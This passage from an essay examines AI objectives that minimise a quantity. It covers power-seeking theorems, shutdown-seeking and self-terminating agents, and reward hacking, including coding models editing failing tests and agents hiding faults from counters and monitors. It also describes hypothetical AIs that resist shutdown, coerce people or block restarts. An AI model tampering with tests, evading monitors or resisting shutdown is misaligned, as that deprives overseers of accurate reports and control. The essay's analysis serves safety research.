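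The result for satisficers is less alarming than it may sound, because it depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable outcomes. Suppose 100 final outcomes would keep the reservoir's contamination below 5 grams, and 90 of them are possible only if the agent stays switched on against its operators' wishes. A satisficer that picks one of the 100 at random and does whatever is needed to reach it will defy its operators 90 per cent of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer could instead try the operators' usual methods first and stop at the first one that works. Its choice would then depend on the order of the options as well as their expected utilities, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

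"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" also discusses how this might apply to trained systems, using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is difficult because rewards are rare. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it end up anywhere else. Go-Explore, a more recent one, searches much more widely, so changing the rewards can send it to many different places. The paper speculates that training methods generally become more retargetable in this way as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones would therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

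Their discussion of the game also includes a case where the agent stays in the room. If the only reward is for staying in the starting position, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If that reward were moved to the end of the game, a capable algorithm would learn to finish it. Most positions, if rewarded, would draw the agent out of the room, but that is a fact about the whole set of possible rewards. It gives no reason to expect the agent to leave when its designers have put the reward at the start.

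### When the empty outcome always scores zero

The same point matters for floor-bounded objectives, because the count of four in six allows any outcome to have any score, but the definition of Q may fix one of those scores in advance. If Q is suffering, for example, an empty world must score zero.

If the three outcomes are now an empty world and two inhabited ones, with 0, 5 and 10 units of suffering, only two of the six permutations remain, because the empty world must have 0.

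| Suffering if empty, inhabited A, inhabited B | Minimiser picks |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | Empty world |
| 0, 10, 5 | Empty world |

The minimiser picks the empty world in both cases. The other four permutations would assign no suffering to an inhabited world and 5 or 10 units to the empty one, which makes no sense if Q measures suffering.

The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here. The definition of retargetability that Turner and Tadepalli use for their main result requires each reassigned set of utilities to be one that the agent could actually have, and no such reassignment makes the minimiser choose an inhabited world. Adding more inhabited worlds doesn't change this. With 99 of them and one empty world, a minimiser would choose an inhabited world under 99 per cent of all permutations, but under none of those that keep the zero assigned to the empty world.

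This agent doesn't seek power in the theorems' sense, since an empty world offers it very few options. That doesn't make the inhabitants any safer. The result that most goals favour keeping options open was supposed to be worrying, but it would have helped them if it had applied here, because the agent would then have had a reason not to empty the world.

A satisficer is less likely than a minimiser to choose the empty world. If it accepts up to 5 units of suffering, the empty world and one inhabited world both qualify, and it picks between them at random, choosing each half the time. If 99 inhabited worlds qualified, it would choose the empty one only 1 per cent of the time. Choosing at random could lead a satisficer to defy its operators, but in this case it would usually spare everyone.

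The conclusion also holds only if no other outcome scores zero, and an inhabited world without suffering would tie with the empty one. For many objectives, the lowest score is unrelated to whether the world is empty. An agent that minimises the number of unanswered letters in an office could reach zero by answering them all, burning them or closing the office, and its designers would have to find out which was easiest.

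Ruling out the empty outcome blocks the drastic route to zero but doesn't remove the danger, because the ordinary argument about power then applies again. Suppose the reservoir agent can't drain the reservoir, and can either accept shutdown or keep running in one of two ways. If we don't know which of the three would leave the least contamination, we again have three outcomes and six permutations, and the minimiser keeps running under four of them.

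### Seeking power in order to give it up

Pac-Man can run into a ghost by taking one wrong turn, and Smart's ruler already had the weapon. But almost any real agent would need a long time and a great deal of control over a world to empty it. It would need that power even though it would have no use for power once the world was empty.

Suppose Q is 10 units a day and the daily discount factor is 0.9, as in the first reservoir example. If the agent accepts shutdown today, Q stays at 10 forever and the discounted total is 100. If it instead spends five days gaining control and then empties the world, Q falls to zero and the total is only about 41. The agent therefore resists shutdown.

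Suppose an agent in control can choose among four lasting outcomes: staying in control, repairing the world, returning it to how it was, or emptying it. With random rewards between 0 and 1, being in control has a POWER of 4/5, while shutdown and the empty world each have a POWER of 1/2. The agent's POWER therefore rises to 4/5 when it gains control and falls to 1/2 once it has finished.

Turner and colleagues distinguish where an agent settles from where it goes on the way. A robot that doesn't stay in the middle of a room for ever may still cross it. The distinction also matters for a minimiser, because we can infer almost nothing about how much power it had earlier from how little it ends up with.

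This conclusion follows from the agent's particular objective and circumstances, not from counting permutations, and different circumstances would change it. If emptying the world took 50 days and added 20 units a day to Q during that time, the total would be about 298, and the agent would accept shutdown. If someone handed the agent Smart's weapon, it wouldn't need extra power.

### The attraction of near-absolute power

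A more general result applies even when the zero can't move. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of probabilities it could give to the possible outcomes. Suppose a new situation would let the agent do everything it can do now and also shift the probabilities a little further in any direction. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes, including a minimiser whose quantity is zero in the empty world, would then strictly prefer the new situation.

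It leaves out only the minimisers that can already make Q zero for certain, because they can't raise the probability of that outcome above 1. Some increase in power would help any other minimiser.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also considers agents with random goals, assuming that every permutation of their utilities is equally likely. An objective with a fixed zero violates that assumption. He proves that even for agents that satisfy it, no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts which one they are more likely to choose.

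An example with ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power shows why. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1 in 9. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others with 1 in 12.

| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and nine are worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
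| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A floor-bounded objective can produce an agent that is easy to please or one that is hard to please. An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent its one bad outcome. The reservoir's agent is like this if the water will almost certainly stay clean and the only real threat is a flood from the tannery, so it will mainly want to prevent the flood. An agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about its one good outcome. A strict minimiser of suffering is like this if it finds nearly every inhabited future about equally terrible and only the empty one acceptable, as it may, and it will then want whatever power makes the empty future more likely. Both agents have a maximum utility of zero, so that maximum doesn't determine which kind of power an agent will want.

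Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such an agent would have both vetoes and boosts, so the difficulty of comparing them disappears. He allows exceptions when the agent's prospects are already very good or when seeking power would have serious drawbacks. The first exception covers a minimiser with almost no Q left, but not one told to end all suffering.

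He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza together, and each would accept any toppings that another suggested, then each has complete power over the pizza. People are unlikely to accept the end of the world, so a strict minimiser of suffering could probably get the power it wanted only by taking power from them.

### What a count of goals predicts about one agent

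The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, which Tarsney and Thorstad both discuss, he argues that it is easy to define power so that it is useful to everyone, but that the thesis then becomes uninteresting. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds some tendency for agents to keep their options open. Gallow denies that this would lead them to disempower humanity, since a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options. He also distinguishes a tendency to preserve options from a tendency to make their survival as likely as possible.

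His first reply assumes the agent has some use for other people. That is plausible for an agent with unknown goals, but a minimiser of suffering gains from the options other people provide only if those options help it reduce suffering.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2026), Thorstad had already questioned whether these theorems reveal much about the danger from AI, focusing on those of Turner and colleagues. One of his objections is that power in their sense could serve any purpose, including helping humanity, drinking green tea or saving whales. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that already wanted to disempower people, but an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to disempower anyone.

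Thorstad also devises an escape route called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the outside world, and the theorem then implies that most permutations favour entering Dreamland. Either we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer. But if the agent treats Dreamland like a single shutdown state, it is hard to see why the number of states should ever have mattered.

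The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If we count death by a red ghost, a pink ghost and a blue ghost as three separate outcomes, the game has five endings, and only two of them involve fruit. Both the maximiser and the minimiser now survive under two-fifths of the permutations instead of two-thirds, although only our description of the game has changed. The result for a fixed zero is more robust, because however many outcomes we divide the empty world into, each scores zero and the minimiser picks one of them.

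Thorstad also objects that permutations don't predict how a given agent will behave. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations would make him a criminal. But this doesn't mean that he is lucky to be honest, or that a slightly different upbringing would have made him dangerous. He thinks the same could be true of an AI whose values favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They count every permutation equally, but note that designers are more likely to specify some than others and usually try to specify good ones.

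This objection is convincing when we know the agent's objective. If the objective is to minimise suffering, we should work out what would minimise suffering, and it is irrelevant that most other objectives would favour something else. The objection offers no general reassurance, because what that objective favours may be worse than what most others favour. We can also know an objective without knowing its consequences. A designer who chooses an innocent-sounding Q may have no idea which outcome minimises it.

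With trained systems, we may not even know the objective. Turner has become much more critical of his early work for a related reason. In their 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli warn that reward shapes a system during training, but that the trained system doesn't necessarily try to obtain reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had "misdirected thousands of hours" of his own time into proving power-seeking theorems. He now considers optimal policies a misleading guide to what trained systems will do, though he still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan by comparing outcomes.

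In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the theorems better reflect how agents are trained. They assume that an agent learns one of the many goals that fit the rewards it received in training. These goals can differ in how they value situations the agent has not met. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid shutting down.

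Their approach suggests that a designer can't rely on the zero point staying where they set it. If the reservoir agent never encounters an empty reservoir in training, many goals would fit what it has learned. Some would treat an empty reservoir as perfectly clean, and others as a disaster. Counting goals may then be a reasonable way to express our ignorance, if we have no better information about which of them training tends to produce.

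## When an agent scores best by ceasing to exist

Self-preservation, the most cited example of a means that almost any goal would favour, helps an agent only if continuing to exist improves its score. An agent whose reward is minus Q never receives more than zero at any step, and usually receives less. If these negative rewards end when the agent ceases to exist, its best plan may be to do so at once.

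### How AIXI values its own death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a result of this kind for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler programs and adjusts the weights as percepts arrive. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could do these calculations, so AIXI is mainly used to prove things about idealised agents.

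Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. If there are two possible percepts and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death. AIXI chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so it can't act again if no percept arrives.

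They compare this definition with one in which death is an absorbing state with a reward of zero at every step. Their Theorem 5 shows that every policy has the same value under both definitions. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a value of exactly zero, although nobody assigned it one.

Two further theorems cover a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and the agent can expect to earn something, it avoids any action that leads to certain death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

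### Shifting the rewards below zero

Suppose an agent can run for up to three steps and earns 0.5 at each. Its designers then subtract 1 from every reward, so it now earns −0.5 per step. The totals, without discounting, are as follows.

| Plan | Rewards of 0.5 | Rewards of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Run for all three steps | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Die after one step | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 |

Running for all three steps was the best plan before the shift and is the worst plan after it.

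Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change how plans rank, because plans that last equally long all lose the same amount. But an agent that dies at once loses nothing, because it has no steps to subtract from. If the designers made death an explicit state and lowered its reward from 0 to −1 too, dying at once would score −3 and would again be the worst plan. Shutdown is a state of this kind in the permutation theorems, so capping rewards at zero didn't change how it compared with the other states.

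A floor-bounded objective produces rewards at or below zero, so an agent scores better by dying than by living unless it can keep Q at exactly zero. In that case, living and dying score the same, and the agent has no preference between them.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next, and they study agents that assume the worst. Such an agent would count each missing step as the lowest possible reward, which is 0 if rewards run from 0 to 1 and −1 if they run from −1 to 0. The shift would therefore make no difference to it, and stopping early would never look better than continuing. They also describe agents whose designers can give any utility to a history that ends. The attraction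 of death therefore depends on a convention about what happens to the score when the agent stops, and designers can choose a different one.

### Trained systems that cut their losses

Much practical reinforcement learning assigns death a value of zero by convention. Training happens in episodes, and the system usually receives no more reward after an episode ends.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how this affects systems that learn by imitation. In the method they studied, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from a human or machine expert, and the learner gets a higher reward for moves that look like the expert's. Researchers had been using several formulas for this reward, and the choice of formula gave learners an incentive that had nothing to do with the expert.

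| Reward for each step | Sign | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | Make the episode last |
| log D | Always negative | End the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but tends to be negative early in training | End the episode, at least at first |

They illustrated the first problem with a task that an expert completes in two moves. The moves earn rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48, or 0.77 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. A learner that makes the first move, goes back and then makes both moves earns about 1.06. Going back earns almost nothing, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the first move twice.

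They also tested a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave every move a probability of 0.5. With the first formula, the learner received the same positive reward at every step, whatever it did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the learner still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It had seen no demonstrations, but it learned to stay upright because each further step earned more reward.

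The same formula failed to teach a robot arm to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by treating the end of an episode as a separate state and having the discriminator learn its value. The arm then learned quickly. In effect, they replaced the automatic zero with a value based on whether the expert's episodes ended that way.

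The opposite problem, agents ending episodes to escape penalties, still affects driving simulators. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025), Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues trained simulated road users with the third formula. A vehicle's episode ends when it crashes or leaves the road. Because the discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, average rewards tend to be negative, so agents often learn to end their episodes as fast as possible. An earlier fix added 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjusted the added amount during training to keep the average reward at a chosen positive level. For one existing model, this cut the share of vehicles that collided from 1.09 to 0.67 per cent on one dataset and from 1.38 to 0.70 per cent on another. Both versions added a positive amount, so the figures don't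 show how badly the vehicles would have driven without one. When the target was too high, the simulated traffic became less realistic because the agents favoured staying in the episode over driving like people.

A robotics experiment may be another example. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to steer around two pillars to reach a goal, with a small penalty for every step. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and an arm trained without a penalty for getting close to the pillars ended up colliding every time. When collisions no longer ended the episode, arms trained without that proximity penalty reached the goal safely 92.5 per cent of the time. This is what one would expect if the first arm was colliding to escape the step penalties, but Hao describes the collisions as a failure to learn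 and doesn't offer that explanation.

Engineers now often choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to move, adds a constant positive reward at each step to discourage behavior that ends episodes early. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that keeps every reward negative for tasks in which success ends the episode, because positive rewards encourage robots to put off finishing.

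*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports the result most relevant to shutdown. It studies training in which a human expert can press an emergency stop. The robot learned to avoid being stopped even when the stop carried no penalty, because a stop ended the episode and the robot lost all later rewards. Its success rate also collapsed. The remedy was to let the episode end but calculate the robot's score as if it had continued, so the human could still stop the robot without lowering its score.

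These systems needn't have had any concept of death, or any desire for it. Training simply reinforced whatever behaviour happened to end the penalties.

### Doing nothing instead of dying

An agent that can't end its episode can sometimes escape penalties by doing nothing. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a comparison of memory systems for trained agents, tested a small penalty for every step off the path in MysteryPath, a game in which an agent must find a hidden path. The penalty didn't change the best possible play, since a perfect player never leaves the path. But agents of every design stopped succeeding altogether and stayed on known safe squares until the 128-step limit. The same penalty didn't cause a collapse in a different game, which had no safe place to wait.

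Language models can fail in the same way. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained models to do tasks such as administering a computer system. When the models were trained only with penalties for breaking rules, task success fell to zero in every run. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap" and recommend always combining penalties with a reward for completing the task. On tasks that required typing commands into a real computer system, a model trained with both took 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one rewarded only for success. It also took about three times as many useful actions, although both models rarely completed the tasks.

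These agents were harmless because the penalties covered only their own actions. If the reservoir agent did nothing, the tannery would go on leaking.

### Its own penalties or harm in the world

Two objectives can use the same Q and still give an agent opposite incentives about whether to survive. One adds up the penalties the agent receives while it is running, and the other adds up Q in the world, whether or not the agent is running.

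Suppose the reservoir agent's filters keep contamination down to 1 gram a day, and without them it would be 10 grams a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two objectives compare as follows.

| Objective | Score if it keeps running | Score if it shuts down today |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise its own penalties | −10 | 0 |
| Minimise contaminant in the water | −10 | −100 |

The first agent has a strong reason to stop and no reason to survive. The second agent's utility is also capped at zero, but it has as much reason to survive as any agent with work left to do. It would willingly shut down if it was adding more contaminant than it removed, or if a better system was waiting to take over.

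A designer who wants the second objective can easily produce the first by accident, by setting the daily reward to minus Q and ending the count when the agent stops. A designer who wants an agent that is willing to stop can make the opposite mistake, by giving the shutdown state a reward based on the water's later condition. The agent will then resist being switched off.

This distinction limits what Martin and colleagues' result implies about minimising suffering. An agent that minimised only its own suffering could achieve its goal by ceasing to exist. But if the goal were to minimise everyone's suffering, others would go on suffering after the agent was gone, so the negative rewards wouldn't give it a reason to die. It would still have reason to survive, so that it could carry out rescue missions and prevent life from evolving again.

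Even the first agent could do harm. If its off switch is hard to reach, it will accept a one-off penalty of up to 10 to stop today, because continuing would bring penalties totalling 10. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would accept up to 1,000. Damage to anyone else affects its choice only if the designers included that damage in its penalties.

### A tripwire that depends on the agent's own ability

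Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect as a safety measure. An AI with negative rewards would keep working as long as it couldn't destroy itself. Once it became capable enough, it would destroy itself instead of continuing to improve until it threatened people.

Their proposal addresses a weakness of other tripwires. Designers usually have to specify a forbidden condition, such as using more than a certain amount of computing power, and a clever enough AI might find a way round it. Under this proposal, the AI has no reason to evade the tripwire, because reaching it is the AI's objective.

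However, the AI would have to become able to destroy itself after it became useful but before it became dangerous. Ordinary software might be able to destroy itself by deleting a few files, so developers would have to make self-destruction harder. The AI would then have a reason to develop whatever abilities it needed to overcome their barriers. Martin and colleagues also admit that such an AI would pose a risk of its own, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. For example, the quickest way for Konstantinidis and colleagues' vehicles to end an episode was to crash or leave the road.

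Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, because it never observes its own death. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that an action kills it half the time or never kills it. After surviving the action once, it puts the chance that the action is dangerous at one in three. After surviving five times, it puts it at one in 33. An agent that wanted to die but kept surviving would eventually conclude that the method didn't work, even if it did, and might look for a more powerful one.

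Martin and colleagues call the tripwire tentative, and they warn against assuming that all agents would behave like the idealised ones they studied.

### An AI whose only goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea into a fuller proposal. They propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, then putting obstacles in its way and removing them once it has completed tasks for people. For example, the shutdown button could be in a safe that the AI could open only by breaking a code. If the AI secretly learned to hack, it would use that skill to open the safe and switch itself off.

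They argue that this goal is easier to specify than human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as using less than a certain amount of computing power, and could train the AI by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. But the AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it.

The proposal also solves part of the problem of an agent that never stops checking its work. Bostrom's AI can always recount its paperclips, but an AI that has shut down can't check anything. It is also hard for an AI to wrongly believe it has shut down, since having any belief shows that it hasn't. Goldstein and Robinson compare this to Descartes's argument that a thinking being can be certain that it exists. An agent minimising contamination can't be as certain about how contaminated the water is.

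In practice, the AI may stop before doing anything useful. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small example in an image model that draws a picture, repairs it over several rounds and then declares it done. In the version that worked best, the model lost 0.5 for declaring a wrong picture done. When the researchers also added a bonus for correctly declaring a picture done and a penalty for changing pictures that were already right, the model began stopping too soon. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong pictures it had declared done, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 79 per cent. For a shutdown-seeking AI, all the reward would come from stopping, so the obstacles to stopping would have to be much stronger than that 0.5 penalty.

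### Threatening people to get switched off

A more serious objection is that an AI that wants to be shut down has a reason to make people want to shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015, and preferred agents that would be indifferent to being switched off. An AI that runs a hospital's records could corrupt them until the staff turn it off, and do more damage if they hesitate.

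Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could learn from such failures and change the next version's environment. If the AI misbehaved, they could shut it down slowly, first reducing its computing power until it was still running but could no longer manipulate anyone. Doing its work would then be a better way for the AI to get shut down than causing trouble. Another option is to use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, and then deploy AIs with other goals. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the deployed AIs would lose the tripwire.

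Their reply works for an AI whose worst threat is a disturbing picture. It is much weaker for an AI that could do serious damage before anyone responded, because developers can learn from the first failure only if they survive it. A slow shutdown also leaves a dangerous AI running for longer. And people can't credibly promise to ignore the threat, because they should switch off a harmful system.

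How designers implement the goal affects the AI's incentive to make threats. An AI that only wants to be off eventually has no reason to hurry, so it would choose the most reliable route. Goldstein and Robinson mention that systematically negative rewards, as in Martin and colleagues' work, might embed the goal more deeply, but these would give the AI a reason to hurry. Suppose it loses 1 unit of reward a day and can earn its shutdown by working for a year, losing 365 units in total. If it makes a threat instead, it has a 90 per cent chance of being switched off after one day, but must still work the full year if the threat fails. It would lose about 37 units on average by making the threat, so it makes it.

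*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a reason to think that indifference is also hard to achieve. Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button, never try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves that agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Indifference is also fragile in the three-step example. The agent doesn't care when it stops if the reward is exactly zero at every step, but a slightly higher constant reward makes it want to continue and a slightly lower one makes it want to stop.

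### Making sure nobody restarts it

Most software can be restarted after shutdown, but Martin and colleagues define death as a state the agent never leaves. An agent that wants to stay off permanently has to care about what people do after it stops. Its objective then resembles minimizing harm in the world, because a restart would add to its losses even though the agent was off when someone decided to restart it.

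Suppose the AI loses 1 unit every day it runs, with a daily discount factor of 0.99. Once it is off, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone will restart it and never let it stop again. Its expected loss after shutting down is about 50 units, so it would accept a one-off penalty of up to that amount to make a restart impossible. The reservoir agent would have accepted almost exactly the same penalty to prevent anyone from switching it off.

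The incentive depends on how easily the AI could shut down again. If it could do so one day after each restart, its expected loss would be only about 1 unit. But Goldstein and Robinson's design deliberately makes shutdown difficult, because otherwise the AI would do no work. That difficulty also increases the AI's expected loss from a restart.

Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that tries to disempower humanity before shutting itself down, so that people can't stop it from trying again if its first attempt to shut down fails. They think simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable, since people would resist a takeover. They add that people who noticed a takeover attempt could let the AI shut down immediately. This would end the confrontation but give the AI what it wanted, so a policy of always giving in would make takeover attempts more attractive, unless the AI expected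 the shutdown to be temporary.

An AI might also create other AIs to help it finish its tasks, and these helpers might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to give its helpers a safe goal, for the same reasons human designers would. That seems doubtful for an AI that cares only about its own shutdown, because nothing the helpers did after it was off would matter to it. It would care about their safety only if they might delay its shutdown or restart it.

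What the AI counts as itself also matters. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that regarded every copy or similar version as itself might try to destroy the world to keep them all off. An empty world would then be its best outcome, as it is for a strict minimiser of suffering.

An AI that aims for temporary shutdown has no reason to prevent restarts, but it might set up defences before it stopped so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. This is more likely if it has another goal to return to. An AI that wanted to be shut down once, and didn't care what happened afterwards, would have no reason to do either, but it would also have no reason to work after its first restart.

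## How trained systems reach zero by removing or hiding what is counted

A simulated car that crashes to avoid further penalties stops the count. Trained systems can also tamper with a count while it continues, and researchers have documented cases of this since the 1990s.

### Repairing, removing and hiding

An item adds to a count only if it exists, has the fault in question and registers with whatever does the counting. For n items,

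Count = e₁f₁r₁ + e₂f₂r₂ + … + eₙfₙrₙ

where e is 1 if the item exists, f is 1 if it is faulty and r is 1 if the counter registers it, and each is 0 otherwise. A single zero makes a term vanish, so an agent can bring the count to zero by repairing the items, removing them or hiding them. The reservoir agent could filter the water, drain the reservoir or disconnect the sensor.

Removal and hiding need different remedies. If a system drains the reservoir, no contaminant is left in it, so even a perfect sensor would detect no problem. The designers' mistake was choosing the wrong Q. If the system disconnects the sensor instead, the reading changes but Q does not, so a second sensor would help.

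Whether an action removes or hides what is counted can depend on what the designers meant to count. When an agent deletes a software test that keeps failing, it removes a failing test if Q is the number of failing tests, but hides a bug if Q is the number of bugs in the program.

### Deleted answers and a bucket

The early cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a program, keep the ones that score best and vary those again. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment on landing aircraft. The algorithm's solution applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score.

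*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of digital evolution surprising researchers, including two about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate repair by how far the program's output differed from reference output stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare, found no errors and gave full marks to programs that were still broken. In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a program that sorted lists, and the tests checked whether anything in the result was out of order. The winning program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items to be out of order.

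Deleting the reference files hid the errors. Emptying the list removed every item that could have been in the wrong place. The argument about world destruction has the same logic.

The best-known example of hiding is a grid puzzle in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), based on a suggestion by Toby Ord. An agent waters tomatoes that keep drying out, and it earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. When it steps on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered. Trained agents learned to use the bucket and stop watering. Thorstad describes their goal as minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes, which is the same as maximising the number that look watered, since the number of tomatoes is fixed.

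None of these algorithms had any information about what tomatoes or sorted lists are for. Language models do, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grid puzzles into text and gave them to four models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 for tomatoes that looked watered and 3.41 for tomatoes that were actually watered. Two other models' scores also differed, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

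This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-5-mini exploited the bucket only partially, since an agent that exploited it fully could have collected about 55 points. Çağatan and Zhao also deliberately withheld the purpose of each puzzle. GPT-5-mini was therefore not told that anyone wanted live tomatoes, and its neglect of them doesn't show that it disregarded what people wanted. In a different puzzle, a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its score for real progress from about −9 to 22, though the maximum was about 45.

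### Coding agents and failing tests

The number of failing tests is a floor-bounded objective that programmers use every day. A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two standard collections, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), and changed the tests to contradict the written description of the task. For example, if a function should return 2, the test might require 3. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could reduce the number of failures to zero only by cheating.

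GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value, and on 54 per cent of those with two contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a test that required two things to be different so that it required them to be the same, and added a comment justifying the change. GPT-5 used a wider range of tricks, and once created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two incompatible tests both passed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changing the tests, expected outputs or other material that decides whether code is correct. The term would also cover GenProg's deletion of files.

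The experiment made it impossible to reach zero honestly, so these rates measure how often agents tamper with tests when they can't repair the last few faults. An agent told to eliminate every error, or all suffering, could easily end up in that position. The rates can't be used to estimate how often agents tamper with tests in ordinary work.

On the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, how often models cheated depended heavily on the instructions. The loosest version told models to pass all the tests, and a second version dropped that demand. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under both. The strictest version told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54 per cent of the time under strict wording, but letting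 it end the task by asking for human help cut that to 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. For the OpenAI models at least, adding a second acceptable way to finish reduced cheating more than dropping the demand for zero failures.

A second counter also helps, as expected if systems are hiding what is counted. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating almost disappeared, but honest performance also fell. *SpecBench* (2026) lets agents see one set of tests and scores them on another. The gap between the two results shows how much passing the visible tests overstates an agent's success. A language model is less reliable as a second counter. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. One monitor let a cheat through because the agent had described it as preserving "backward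 compatibility".

### Newer models

Later measurements show some improvement. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, or 20 per cent when the instructions warned against it. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent without the warning and 37.5 per cent with it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments that used the same kind of faulty test. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then added one sentence to the instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating rose from 4 of 68 agents without the sentence to 30 of 68 with it, even though the instructions still included the rule against cheating. The task was no harder,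 but the agents had now been told that the count decided whether they had succeeded.

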